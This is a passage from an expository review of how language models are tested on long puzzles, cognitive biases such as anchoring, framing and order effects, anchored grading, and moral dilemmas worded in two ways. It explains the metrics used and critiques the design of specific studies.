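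They got much further by having the models predict eight moves ahead and combining the overlapping predictions by vote. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour, which takes 288 moves, and 80% of those with 17. In Apple's experiment, the models' accuracy had collapsed by four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves. But GPT-5.2 had a great deal of support from an outside program that kept track of the board and the votes, and each 16-checker solution used nearly nine million tokens, so the result doesn't show that the model could solve the puzzle in one reply.

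The length of the list is no longer an obstacle when models can answer with code. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. By 2026, Raju and Netrapalli took it for granted that models can easily write programs for such tasks.

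Shojaee and colleagues reply that these programs are probably in the training data, and compare the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They have a point about the training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise in textbooks. A correct program shows that a model can reproduce the usual solution, but not that it could have derived one. A puzzle with an unfamiliar extra rule would be a better test of whether it can.

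### Checking each size

Testing a model on puzzles of increasing size can show where its answers stop being reliable for a given format and token limit. To find out why, the tester has to change one source of difficulty at a time. Raju and Netrapalli varied the number of moves while keeping the number of disks fixed, and Pushkin and Abbé separated choosing a move from updating the board. It also helps to record the first wrong move and to count unfinished move lists separately from wrong ones.

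This method doesn't work if some puzzle sizes have no solution, because every model then scores zero on those sizes, however well it reasons. Checking whether a solution exists is usually easy. For example, six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two river banks in only 8,192 ways, so a short program can search them all and find that no safe route exists.

The tester also needs to calculate how many tokens the shortest correct answer takes in the tested model's tokenizer, and leave room for the model's chain of thought. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids unsolvable puzzles by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and avoids the token limit by stopping at eight disks. Eight disks are enough to show the start of the collapse, and the complete list of moves uses only a small part of the limit.

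## Anchoring, framing and order tests from psychology

Unlike the enlarged puzzles, many judgments have no solution that a program can check, such as how much of a budget to spend on advertising or what to pay for a used bicycle. Psychologists study such judgments by asking two groups of people the same question, with one detail changed that shouldn't matter, and comparing the answers. This method suits language models well because a tester can ask the same model both versions in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other.

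### Anchors, frames and an index

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the difference is a bias, called anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, note that anchoring also appears in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, and that expertise and incentives to be accurate don't remove it.

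To compare experiments with different anchors, researchers divide the shift in the estimate by the distance between the anchors:

*anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)*

The anchoring index is the difference between two estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. If anchors of 20 and 80 produce estimates of 35 and 50, the index is 15/60 = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) credits the index to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995).

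A control condition without an anchor shows how much each anchor contributed. Suppose the estimate in the example is 40 when the question mentions no number. Then the low anchor moved the estimate down 5 points out of a possible 20, and the high anchor moved it up 10 out of a possible 40, so each has an index of 0.25. If the control estimate had been 50, the low anchor would have caused the whole difference between the two anchored estimates.

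Framing experiments change how a choice is described but keep its outcomes the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that everyone would die. The two choices have the same outcomes, but most people took the certain option when the question was about saving lives and the gamble when it was about deaths. Each wording serves as the control for the other, and the size of the effect is the difference between the proportions of each group that took the certain option.

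Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran the wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small open-weight models, none newer than Gemma-2B. The prompt stated where a roulette wheel had landed, asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller, and asked for a best guess. Valencia-Clavijo read the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling replies, and calculated the average answer they implied. The original question was used only to check the method, because the models might have memorised it. The main results came from questions about other groups of countries, some with new anchors that were still 55 points apart. High anchors mostly raised the average answer, by amounts that varied widely between models.

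Language models tend to repeat numbers they have just processed, so a higher average may come from extra probability on exactly "65%" rather than from an adjusted estimate. The full set of probabilities can separate the two explanations, because an adjusted estimate should also make answers such as 45% and 50% more likely.

### Human biases as a source of hypotheses

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used human biases from the psychology literature to form hypotheses about how a model might fail, and built an experiment to test each one. The hypotheses came from framing, anchoring, availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and attribute substitution (answering an easier question than the one asked). They worked mainly with models that write code, such as OpenAI's Codex, so they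 could check answers by running the program.

Codex made predictable errors depending on how the prompt framed the task, and its programs shifted towards anchor code included in the prompt. Copying a line from earlier in a prompt may have nothing in common with human anchoring, but the test is still useful because knowing about the human bias helped the researchers decide which errors to look for.

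### Thirty biases in 20 models

Later studies measured how many human biases models have and how strong those biases are. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, chosen mostly by how often management research mentions them. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 business scenarios. There were five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three.

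In one anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, in steps of 10%. The treatment differs only by an extra question, which asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. For most of the biases, the score is:

*m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)*

Here *a₁* is the answer in the control, *a₂* is the answer in the treatment, and *k* is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. A one-point shift counts for more at the bottom of the scale. On a seven-point scale with *k* equal to 1, moving from 5 to 4 scores 0.2, while moving from 2 to 1 scores 0.5.

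A fuller version of the formula uses each answer's distance from a reference value. If that value is an anchor of 80 and the answer moves from 40 to 60, the distance falls from 40 to 20, and the score is 20/40 = 0.5. The score equals the anchoring index for a single anchor as long as the answer moves towards the anchor without passing it.

The average score across the models was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Anchoring ranged from −0.05 for the small WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, with GPT-4o at 0.60. On two other biases, the models leaned strongly in the opposite direction from people. They preferred change to the status quo (−0.42) and did not share investors' habit of selling winners and keeping losers (−0.69).

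Malberg and colleagues also ranked the models by average absolute score, which ignores the direction of each shift. That ranking is hard to trust, because the models averaged 0.36, while a program that picked options at random averaged 0.54. Random answers differ a lot between control and treatment, and ignoring direction makes these differences look like bias. When direction was included, the random program correctly averaged zero.

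### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested more models on fewer biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates covering eight biases. They filled in each template 25 times and wrote each version at five levels of detail, giving 27,500 prompts. They ran these on 45 models, some at several temperatures, and collected almost 2.9 million responses.

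Their score is the share of responses that match the biased answer. It ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, though most of the improvement came below about 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced most biases. For availability, the share of biased answers fell from 27.8% with the barest prompts to about 13% with detailed ones, some of which asked for objective or accurate answers. But for overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain, the share rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level of detail.

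These percentages don't measure a shift between a treatment and a control. One example question mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, since the population exceeds 20 million. But a model that didn't know Florida's population might give the same answer without seeing the 130,000 figure. If a question has three options and one counts as biased, random guessing gives a bias rate of 33%, which is well inside the reported range. Replies unrelated to the question lower the percentage, because anything other than the biased answer counts as resistance.

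The two tests can therefore rank the same model differently. Qwen 2.5 72B had the third-highest anchoring score of Malberg and colleagues' 20 models, at 0.63. In Knipper and colleagues' test, it gave anchored answers only 24% of the time, and only four of the 45 models did better. Both results could be right. Choosing a budget share has no correct answer, so the anchor may be the only number available, while a model that knows Florida's population can ignore the traffic figure.

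### CogBias and the first option

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four existing datasets into a benchmark and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For judgment biases, they reused Malberg and colleagues' tests and found average shifts of only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Such averages can hide larger effects, because upward shifts from high anchors can cancel out downward shifts from low ones.

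The effects of order were much larger. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on which came first in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. The opinion result is weaker evidence, because the first option might also be the most sensible or popular one. Reversing the list would show whether the models were responding to an option's position or its content.

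Huang and colleagues warn that effect sizes are not comparable across the four families, because each has its own metric. But they still rank the families from most to least biased, and suggest that the shared ranking reflects the models' architecture. The ranking has little meaning without a common scale. Comparisons within a family are sounder. They show that a prompt warning against the bias made choices on the opinion questions much less dependent on position, but slightly lowered accuracy on the judgment tests.

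### Haggling over a price

Applied studies put the same biases into tasks that people might actually give a model. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models negotiate the price of 161 items from online classified advertisements, twice per item in each condition. In the treatment, the seller's prompt said to open with a price above its target. They measured the result for the buyer as a utility:

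*buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)*

In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The researchers used a fixed rule to set the buyer's highest acceptable price at $2,244, but didn't show this figure to the model. Without anchoring, the seller opened at $2,550 and GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,150, a utility of (2,244 − 2,150)/(2,244 − 1,530) = 0.13. With anchoring, the seller opened at $2,750 and the agreed price was $2,450, a utility of −0.29. Anchoring lowered the buyer's utility by 0.42.

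The table shows the average cost to four buyers. The last column is for negotiations in which the buyer's prompt disclosed the seller's tactic.

| Buyer | Loss of utility, tactic not disclosed | Loss of utility, tactic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Results for QwQ, which was built from Qwen 2.5, support this in both conditions, but o1 was no better than GPT-4o until its prompt disclosed the tactic. The instruction to open high may have made the seller tougher for the rest of the conversation, so the first offer may not be the only cause of the effect.

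Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In Knipper and colleagues' test, QwQ gave anchored answers 22.4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B 27.7%, a much smaller gap than for framing (18.2% against 39.8%). *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that having models reason more before answering did not reduce anchoring. Telling the models to first restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five questions, but with so few questions the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

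### Graders that see an earlier score

Companies increasingly use models to grade the work of other models, and the prompt for grading a revision may still contain the earlier grade. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the earlier grade affects the new one. They had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 in three conditions. The control prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second condition added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

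Across about 185,000 valid replies, seven of the eight models gave lower grades when given the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by an average of 0.71, and its pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

Some of this may not be anchoring. On one creative writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1 would grade the text 4 instead of 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% when the prompt included an earlier score. But it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the anchoring index across those values is close to zero. The model may have been responding to the implication that the text had already failed once.

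On a summarising task, the value of the earlier score did affect the grade. The researchers tried two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions on this task, one requiring step-by-step analysis and one warning it to disregard earlier scores. The slope in the table is the anchoring index estimated from four anchors, which is the change in the grade for each extra point in the earlier score.

| Instructions | Grade without earlier score | Grade with earlier score | Shift | Slope |
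|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The control shows that the warning removed the influence of the number but left the overall penalty as large as before. Someone who compared only high and low anchors would miss that penalty and conclude that the warning had cured the bias. These figures come from one model and one text, so they are not enough to establish which instruction works best in general.

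Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with rules. On 219 of them that an older classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time when shown no earlier label and 68.5% when shown a false one. The warning worked much better here, and accuracy with it was 74.4% in both conditions.

### Examination questions for radiologists

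The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports a test of ten models on 400 examination questions. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto asked each question in a neutral form and with three misleading additions: a confident statement in the style of an expert, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and a prominent but misleading fact, which they called anchoring.

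| Prompt | Text questions (% correct) | Questions with images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8 | 59.5 |
| Expert-style statement | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| Preference for the sophisticated answer | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| Misleading fact | 80.4 | 19.9 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. All three scores for biased prompts on image questions are below that. Random confusion wouldn't produce such low scores, so the additions must have steered the models towards particular wrong answers. Asking a model to look for misleading cues before answering raised accuracy by 15.8 points on image questions and 5.6 on text questions, but didn't restore it to its original level.

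"Anchoring" here differs from anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because a doctor who mentions a finding normally expects the reader to use it, while the number on the wheel is plainly irrelevant. Following the expert-style statement is closer to deferring to a user's view than to a classic judgment bias. The results are a useful warning about leading questions in a clinic, but they can't be compared with an anchoring index.

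### The same questions in three languages

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Hebrew and Russian. It tested them for availability bias and for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief. One question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. Another was a practical version of Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s, in which an airline agent must decide which passengers' documents to check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the published counts.

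| | Yes or no: English | Hebrew | Russian | Document checks: English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 88 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 98 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People | 28 | 67 | 19 | 19 | 29 | 49 |

The word question is a poor way to compare languages because its right answer varies. "No" is more common in the English and Hebrew text collections that the researchers used, and "yes" is more common in the Russian one. A model that always answered "yes" would appear strongly biased in English and perfectly accurate in Russian. This can't explain ChatGPT's good score in Hebrew, where the right answer is the same as in English, but it means that scores can differ between languages even if the model's reasoning doesn't.

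The document question has the same logic in every language, so ChatGPT's drop in Russian is more convincing, but the evidence still comes from a single question. Grander and colleagues asked it 53 times in Russian and 58 times in each of the other languages, which measures how consistently ChatGPT fails that translation. Testing several questions per language would show whether the problem is more general.

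### When an anchor carries information

An anchor from a wheel of fortune should have no effect because it is random, but most of the anchors in these studies were not presented as random. A manager asked about allocating more than 87% of a budget may reasonably infer that someone considers 87% plausible. As with the small kiwis, readers presume that a detail is there for a reason.

The size of a reasonable shift depends on how reliable the anchor seems. Suppose a model's own estimate is 40 and it treats an anchor of 80 as someone else's independent estimate. The best way to combine them is a weighted average:

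*combined estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor*

The weight is *w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)*, where *V₁* is the variance of the model's own estimate and *V₂* is the variance of the anchor. If the anchor's variance is three times that of the model's estimate, *w* is 1/4 and the combined estimate is 50. The shift is 10 out of a possible 40, so the anchoring index is 0.25. An index of 0.25 could therefore reflect bias or a sensible use of a second opinion that isn't very reliable.

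The formula also predicts that an uncertain model should move further toward the anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman (2026) found a similar pattern, in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, but were susceptible when they had low confidence, even if they were right. This fits a rational account but doesn't prove one, because a rational model would give no weight to an anchor it knew was random, however uncertain it was.

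The negotiation results also partly fit. An opening price is normally evidence of what the seller will accept, but it is weaker evidence once the buyer's prompt states that it is inflated. Disclosing the tactic halved the effect for o1 and eliminated it for QwQ. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores, which carried no information, but their prompts presented the scores as genuine earlier evaluations. They conclude only that the new grades were not independent of the old ones. A more direct test for bias is to state the anchor's source and compare the model's answers when the same number is attributed to a wheel spin and to an expert.

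Some other norms in the large batteries are doubtful too. Knipper and colleagues describe two people, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and ask which is the therapist. They count choosing the second as a bias because they consider both equally likely. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. Models also gave the most "biased" answers on this family of questions, which tests representativeness.

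Malberg and colleagues' loss aversion test has an arithmetical problem. It offers a choice between a certain gain of *a* and a gamble with an even chance of winning *λa* or losing *a*, where *λ* is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average is (*λ* − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only when *λ* is greater than 3. If *λ* is 2.5, for example, the gamble yields an average of 0.75*a*, less than the certain gain.

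### Order effects and tests made for people

A preference for whichever option comes first can look like a psychological bias. Malberg and colleagues test for conservatism, the failure to revise a belief enough, with a prompt that contains three arguments for option A, a conclusion that A is clearly better, and then three arguments for B. They also run the test with A and B swapped, and count a consistent preference for the first option as conservatism. Swapping the options rules out a preference for A itself, but not a simple tendency to favour what comes first, which Huang and colleagues found to be strong in some models.

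The remedy is to vary position separately from content. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of the tests. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a similar design for anchors, which moves each one through eight positions in an eight-sentence passage.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* combines nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. Its purpose was to show that a researcher's choice among these versions can change the conclusion, which is a good reason to fix the choice before seeing any results.

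Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of language models often borrow experimental set-ups that rest on assumptions about human performance. They also argue that researchers confuse cognitive effects, such as a shift towards an anchor, with biases, and so overlook ways an effect might be useful.

To test for social desirability bias, Malberg and colleagues ask a model whether statements about itself are true, such as that it is always willing to admit a mistake. They tell the model that its answer will either be kept confidential or made public. This matters to people because they have reputations to protect. Malberg and colleagues dropped 17 statements about emotions and real-world interactions because they couldn't apply to a model, but a promise of confidentiality may not make sense for a model either. The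 average score was 0.07, and it is hard to say what a higher score would have meant.

### Shared biases and where they come from

Anchoring has the best evidence of shifting models' answers in the same direction as people's. Malberg and colleagues found it in nearly all the models they tested, and in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* it was the only bias tested that had a human-like direction. The other biases shifted answers in the opposite direction in every model, with one exception for availability. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which GPT-3 made intuitive mistakes typical of people, while the later models ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them.

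Other biases have no close human equivalent. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models consistently preferred their own earlier responses to alternatives. People are attached to their own work too, but they usually remember producing it, whereas a model in a new conversation does not. A preference for the first option in a list isn't unique to models, since people also favour options near the top, but a rate of nearly 80% is very high.

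The shared biases could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human writing, or from later training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. To find out which, researchers have to train models in different ways and compare them.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining or instruction training by training different pretrained models on different sets of instructions. Patterns of bias were more similar among models that shared a pretrained model than among those that shared a set of instructions. This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than instruction training, at least for the models tested. It doesn't identify what in the pretraining produced the biases, which could be the text, its order or something else about the process.

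Later training can still change how strong a bias is. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction training amplified certain biases, and Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring depends on post-training as well as confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for first options to training on human ratings, but they compared three finished models, none of them without that training, so their experiment can't test this explanation.

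## Moral dilemmas worded in two ways

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers that testers can grade a model against. Some people would lie to protect a friend and others wouldn't, and neither group is clearly wrong. Testers can still use metamorphic testing, because a model should make the same judgment when two questions describe the same choice.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests for two biases. Omission bias is a preference for inaction, in which causing harm counts as worse than allowing the same harm to happen. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favor either "yes" or "no" as an answer, regardless of which choice it stands for.

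Study 1 gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

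Standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several can't isolate omission bias. As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out, saving the larger number usually requires action, so someone who refuses may object to the sacrifice or just prefer not to intervene. Testers also need versions in which doing nothing saves more people.

Study 2, which had 474 participants in the published paper and 490 in the preprint, added logically equivalent wordings. The models leaned towards "no", though Cheung and colleagues note in the preprint that GPT-4o was an exception.

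404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* includes a dilemma in which you are on an important call while your roommate is having a serious problem. Answering "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" means helping, while answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" means staying. A model that answers "no" to both questions has therefore given contradictory advice.

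Omission bias would produce a different pattern, "yes" to staying and "no" to leaving, but so would a sincere belief that the call matters more. To tell these apart, the tester can change the starting point so that the meeting hasn't begun and you are already sitting with your roommate, which makes helping the option that requires no action.

The table shows the four versions for an imaginary model that is evenly divided about helping. A bias toward inaction shifts its answers by 20 points, and a bias toward answering "no" shifts them by 15.

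| Starting point | Question | Answer that means helping | Chance of helping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | 15 |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | 45 |
| With the roommate | Do you leave for the meeting? | No | 85 |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | 55 |

The average probability of helping is 50%, which is the model's actual inclination. Helping is 40 points more likely when it requires no action, and 30 points more likely when "no" is the answer in favor of helping. Each difference is twice the corresponding shift. A tester would think the model callous after asking only the first question, but kind after asking only the third.

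Study 3 used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that responses to the yes and no versions of these questions differed on average by 4.6 percentage points for people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

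### The role of fine-tuning

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, one was further trained as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

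Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. But the comparison covers one family of models and can't show which part of chatbot training caused the biases. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that patterns of bias depend more on a model's pretraining than on its instruction training. Both findings could be right, since a habit of answering "no" may have a different origin from, say, anchoring.

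*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and also found a preference for "no", even when "no" expressed agreement. Replacing options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. This comparison assumes that models don't favour A or B, but they can prefer particular letters too.

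### "Case 1" and "(A)"

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. He concluded that models broadly share people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for the small Llama 2 7B, then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

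In a balanced experiment, a model that always chose (B) would show no preferences. But Takemoto's program did not distribute the groups evenly. In the dilemmas about humans and pets, it linked Case 1 with pets 6,278 times and with humans only 2,039 times, and did the reverse for Case 2. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer one species by three to one, even if it ignored the scenario. Always picking Case 2 would reverse the preference.

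Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open-weight model, changed its answer 19.8% of the time when only the labels changed, and gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of dilemmas. They concluded that current models are incapable of complex moral reasoning.

Their own results support a narrower conclusion. For dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one respect, they checked whether three versions of the prompt produced the same answer. Random guesses between two options would be inconsistent in 75% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were inconsistent in 16% of choices between humans and pets, 22% of choices between more and fewer lives, and 70% of choices between men and women. So it had fairly stable preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but almost no stable preference between men and women.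 Many people would say it shouldn't have one, but the prompt made it choose, so something irrelevant was likely to decide the answer.

Some of the 16 prompts also differed in more than format. One asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". Oh and Demberg sampled at temperature 0.6, so some answers would probably have changed even with the same prompt.

In a control, one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare lives 99% of the time with "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 94% with the letters, so it could follow the instructions. Llama 2 7B did so only 51% of the time with the letters, which is what guessing would give. It couldn't use the letters to express even an obvious choice, so its reversed preferences are no evidence about its values.

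### Separating a preference from a habit

Counterbalancing means pairing each irrelevant feature equally often with each option, so that a habit such as picking the first option isn't mistaken for a preference. For moral questions, the main features are the order of the options, their labels, and whether "yes" or "no" means choosing a given act.

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to calculate both. Let *p₊* be the probability that the model endorses an act when "yes" means endorsing it, and *p₋* the probability when "no" does. Then:

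*stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1*

*response habit = p₊ − p₋*

Stance and habit both run from −1 to 1. A model that always says "no" has *p₊* = 0 and *p₋* = 1, so its stance is 0 and its habit is −1. A model that endorses the act 40% of the time in the first wording and 80% in the second has a weak stance in favour (0.2) and a stronger habit of saying "no" (−0.4).

Cheung and colleagues reverse the question to separate a model's stance from a habit of giving the same answer, and change the starting point to isolate omission bias. But reversing the question doesn't show what the habit is. If a prompt ends with "yes or no", a model that always answers "no" may favour either that word or whichever option comes last. To find out which, the tester has to end half the prompts with "no or yes".

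Huang did this with 20 of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, one of them adapted, on ten models from 2025 and 2026. The main questions asked whether the model approved or opposed an act. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a habit of −0.91, close to always saying "no", when the wording was "yes or no", and about −0.48 when it was "no or yes". The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. These figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the planned sets of questions gave complete usable answers for this model, but the habit is far too large to dismiss.

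In a closer retest, Huang paired the original questions with reversed ones, either taken from Cheung and colleagues or written in the same style. The table shows how often three models, with reasoning off, answered a pair consistently.

| Model | Consistent with "yes or no" (%) | Consistent with "no or yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 52 |

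Haiku 4.5's apparent bias towards "no" depended mostly on the order of two words in the instruction. Sonnet 4.5 was still inconsistent in most cases. The order hardly mattered for GPT-5.6 Luna, but its answers were only about as consistent as random guesses. Cheung and colleagues' finding that models contradict themselves therefore also applies to these newer models, although "a bias towards no" isn't always the right description.

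The wording of the opposite question matters too. On the questions about approving and opposing, Luna's habit was close to zero (−0.08). When the answers were "A" for yes and "B" for no, with the letters and order counterbalanced, Luna leaned towards yes by 0.42. This fell to 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, when Huang replaced "oppose" with a question about the alternative act. Unlike leaving and staying, approving and opposing aren't exact opposites, since someone with no opinion can honestly answer "no" to both.

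### Newer models and close decisions

Newer models don't all favour "no". On the approval questions, Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", by 0.07 with reasoning off and 0.12 at low effort. In GPT-5.5 at high effort and two Gemini models, word, position and label each had an effect of at most 0.06. Reasoning reduced the bias in several models, and moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. But GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. Several of these models now have successors.

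A low average can also mean that a model has firm views on the dilemmas in the test. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

*p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)* and *p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)*, where *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*

Here *θ* is the model's stance, estimated from separate ratings of how acceptable each act is, *m* is the strength of the habit, and *s* is low for a decisive model. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 46 points. If it strongly favours the act (*θ* = 0.8), they are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of 4 points. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so its low average is weak evidence that it would resist the habit on harder ones.

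Huang also removed the answer options and asked the models to say in their own words what they would do. Two other models read the replies and agreed on a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 cases. These decisions ranked the dilemmas much as the ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the newer models have fairly stable moral leanings that a forced "yes" or "no" can hide.

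### Whether a less biased model is a better one

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove cognitive biases. They argue that biases can help as well as harm, depending on the context, and that people use them to reach satisfactory decisions in many situations. They also argue that removing biases doesn't make a model neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction kills the three, but correcting that bias means deciding that the car should kill the one.

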